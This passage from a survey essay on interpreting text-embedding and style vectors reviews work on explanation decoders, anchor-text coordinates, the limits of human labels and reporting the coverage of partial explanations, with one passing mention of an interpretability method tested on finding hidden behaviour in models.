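They also asked four people to pick which of three documents had the same author as a given text. On the tasks the model had got right, their average accuracy was 57% without explanations and 77% with them, a gain of 20 percentage points (reported as 20%). Each person did 20 tasks, and the published accuracies are possible only if the model had got six or seven of each person's tasks right in each condition. The totals would then be 16 right out of 28 without explanations and 20 out of 26 with them. That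 difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so the gain is promising but far from certain.

Agreement also rose, from a kappa of 0.03 to 0.45. But when the model was wrong, people failed to find the right author with or without explanations. A shared explanation can increase agreement without making people's answers correct. Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test faithfulness. They also found that the vectors track topic as well as style, so a description of style may hide that a match depended on topic.

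The region method can describe how a large number of small differences combine, even if none of them has a name. Its main drawback is a loss of detail, since all documents near the same clusters get much the same description.

### Turning a vector into instructions

In *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, Kim and Jurgens (2026) object that a language model generates descriptions like these from the text, so they may not match what the vector contains. They trained a decoder that takes only the vector as input and generates an instruction for producing text in the style the vector represents.

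For training data, they combined one to ten of 1,010 style features, such as "use short, punchy words", into a prompt and had language models answer questions in that style. This gave 1.8 million answers with known prompts. The decoder learned to recover the prompt from the answer's style vector, and it scored much higher than language models that described the text directly. Those models scored below prompts drawn at random from the dataset, though the random prompts had the advantage of being worded as expected.

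In the more informative test, a language model follows the recovered instruction while answering a different question, and the style vector of its answer is compared with that of the original text. The vectors were 12.9% closer than with competing methods for machine-written originals and 26.1% closer for human-written ones. Two other style encoders, not used in training, gave similar results.

This explanation draws on the whole vector and makes a prediction that can fail, but it can't show which part of the vector led to which phrase. The decoder learned only from combinations of the 1,010 features, and the training data was limited to English questions and answers. One of the decoder's outputs includes "flowchart-like logic", and the main tests were automatic, so it is unclear whether several people would understand such phrases the same way.

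*Activation Oracles*, by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), extends the idea to language models' activations in general. It trains models to explain activation vectors in ordinary language. These models matched or beat specialised methods on tests of finding hidden behaviour in models. Their fluent answers still need checking. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many plausible stories can fit any behaviour after the fact, so verbal explanations are especially prone to false positives.

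### Distances to known texts

A third approach replaces an input's coordinates with its similarities to known texts. In *LDIR*, Wang, Shen and Huang (2025) chose up to 500 "anchor" texts, as far apart as possible, from 6.8 million sentences. Each new coordinate is the input's cosine similarity to one anchor. For example, a paper title about recognising names in text scored 0.76 with an anchor on the same subject and 0.36 with one about antennas.

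A text's similarities to a set of anchor texts don't change when we rotate the original space, and anyone can read the anchor behind each number. How much performance drops depends on the task. With the encoder AnglE and 500 anchors, the score for judging similarity fell from 85.9 to 82.8, while the retrieval score fell from 56.2 to 46.7. Part of the loss is unavoidable because AnglE's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so similarities to 500 anchors can't capture differences along at least 524 independent directions.

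Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off between performance and interpretability. An earlier method, which uses the answers to 9,614 yes-or-no questions as coordinates, is more explicit but scored only 77.6 on similarity and 30.0 on retrieval. An anchor score shows that two texts are alike without identifying the property they share. For example, it can show that a dog is closer to a cow than to a car, but not why. The reader also has to take in 500 such scores. Wang and colleagues call for human evaluation, which they didn't carry out.

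### What human labels miss

People find it easiest to label properties they already have words for. This may be why the ready-made style lists in Alshomary and colleagues' study matched the model poorly, though the lists also had only 18 and 57 entries. An explanation that requires short labels would leave out, for example, Han and colleagues' component 90, a brain component whose photographs looked alike for no apparent reason.

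Requiring annotators to agree also favours broad labels. Suppose a collection of 1,000 texts has ten about cats and 90 about other animals, and an axis responds only to the ten about cats. One annotator might label the axis "cats", another "pets" and a third "kittens", but all would accept "animals". If we use "animals" to predict which texts the axis responds to, and test it on the ten cat texts and ten random others, we are right about 95% of the time. If the ten others are about dogs and horses, we are right only half the time.

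Standard tests often miss this. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) checked whether measures of label quality give a lower score when a correct concept is replaced by one that is too broad, or by one too narrow. Most measures failed at least one of these checks. *DECODE* (2026) points out that testing an explanation only on the inputs that most activate a feature doesn't show whether the explanation is specific to those inputs. When the label most people accept replaces the others, it can also hide stable differences between people's concepts.

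The most serious consequence is that audits can miss harmful associations. When Engler and colleagues replaced "Hispanic" with "American" in a sentence, the two words' vectors differed most on scales such as documented–undocumented and regular–irregular. This comparison exposed a harmful association in BERT only because WordNet happened to include those pairs. An association with no matching scale would have gone unnoticed in the unlabelled part of the vector.

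### When a partial account is enough

An explanation made only of legible axes can often be useful without covering everything. In the Hispanic–American comparison, one well-tested axis is enough to establish that a vector contains a harmful association. A few legible axes can rarely show that such an association is absent, because it could be in any direction that nobody has labelled.

Whether a partial account is enough depends on the purpose, so it should come with a statement of its coverage. Four figures would be useful:

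- **The share of the squared length** that the labelled axes hold, for typical inputs and for the worst ones. If the axes overlap, their separate shares can't be added up. For the vector (1, 0), the axes (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) hold 100% and 64%. The right figure is the share within the space that the axes span together.
- **How different inputs with the same explanation can be**, measured by the cosines between real inputs whose labelled values nearly match.
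- **Performance on the intended task** using only the labelled axes, and using only the remainder. If the remainder does just as well, the task may not depend on the labelled axes at all.
- **How well each label predicts new cases**, including near misses and texts from other sources and languages, reported separately from how many annotators agreed on it.

A random half of an embedding's coordinates can keep about 95% of its performance, so a high score for the labelled axes proves little by itself. Researchers should compare it with the score of an equal number of random axes.
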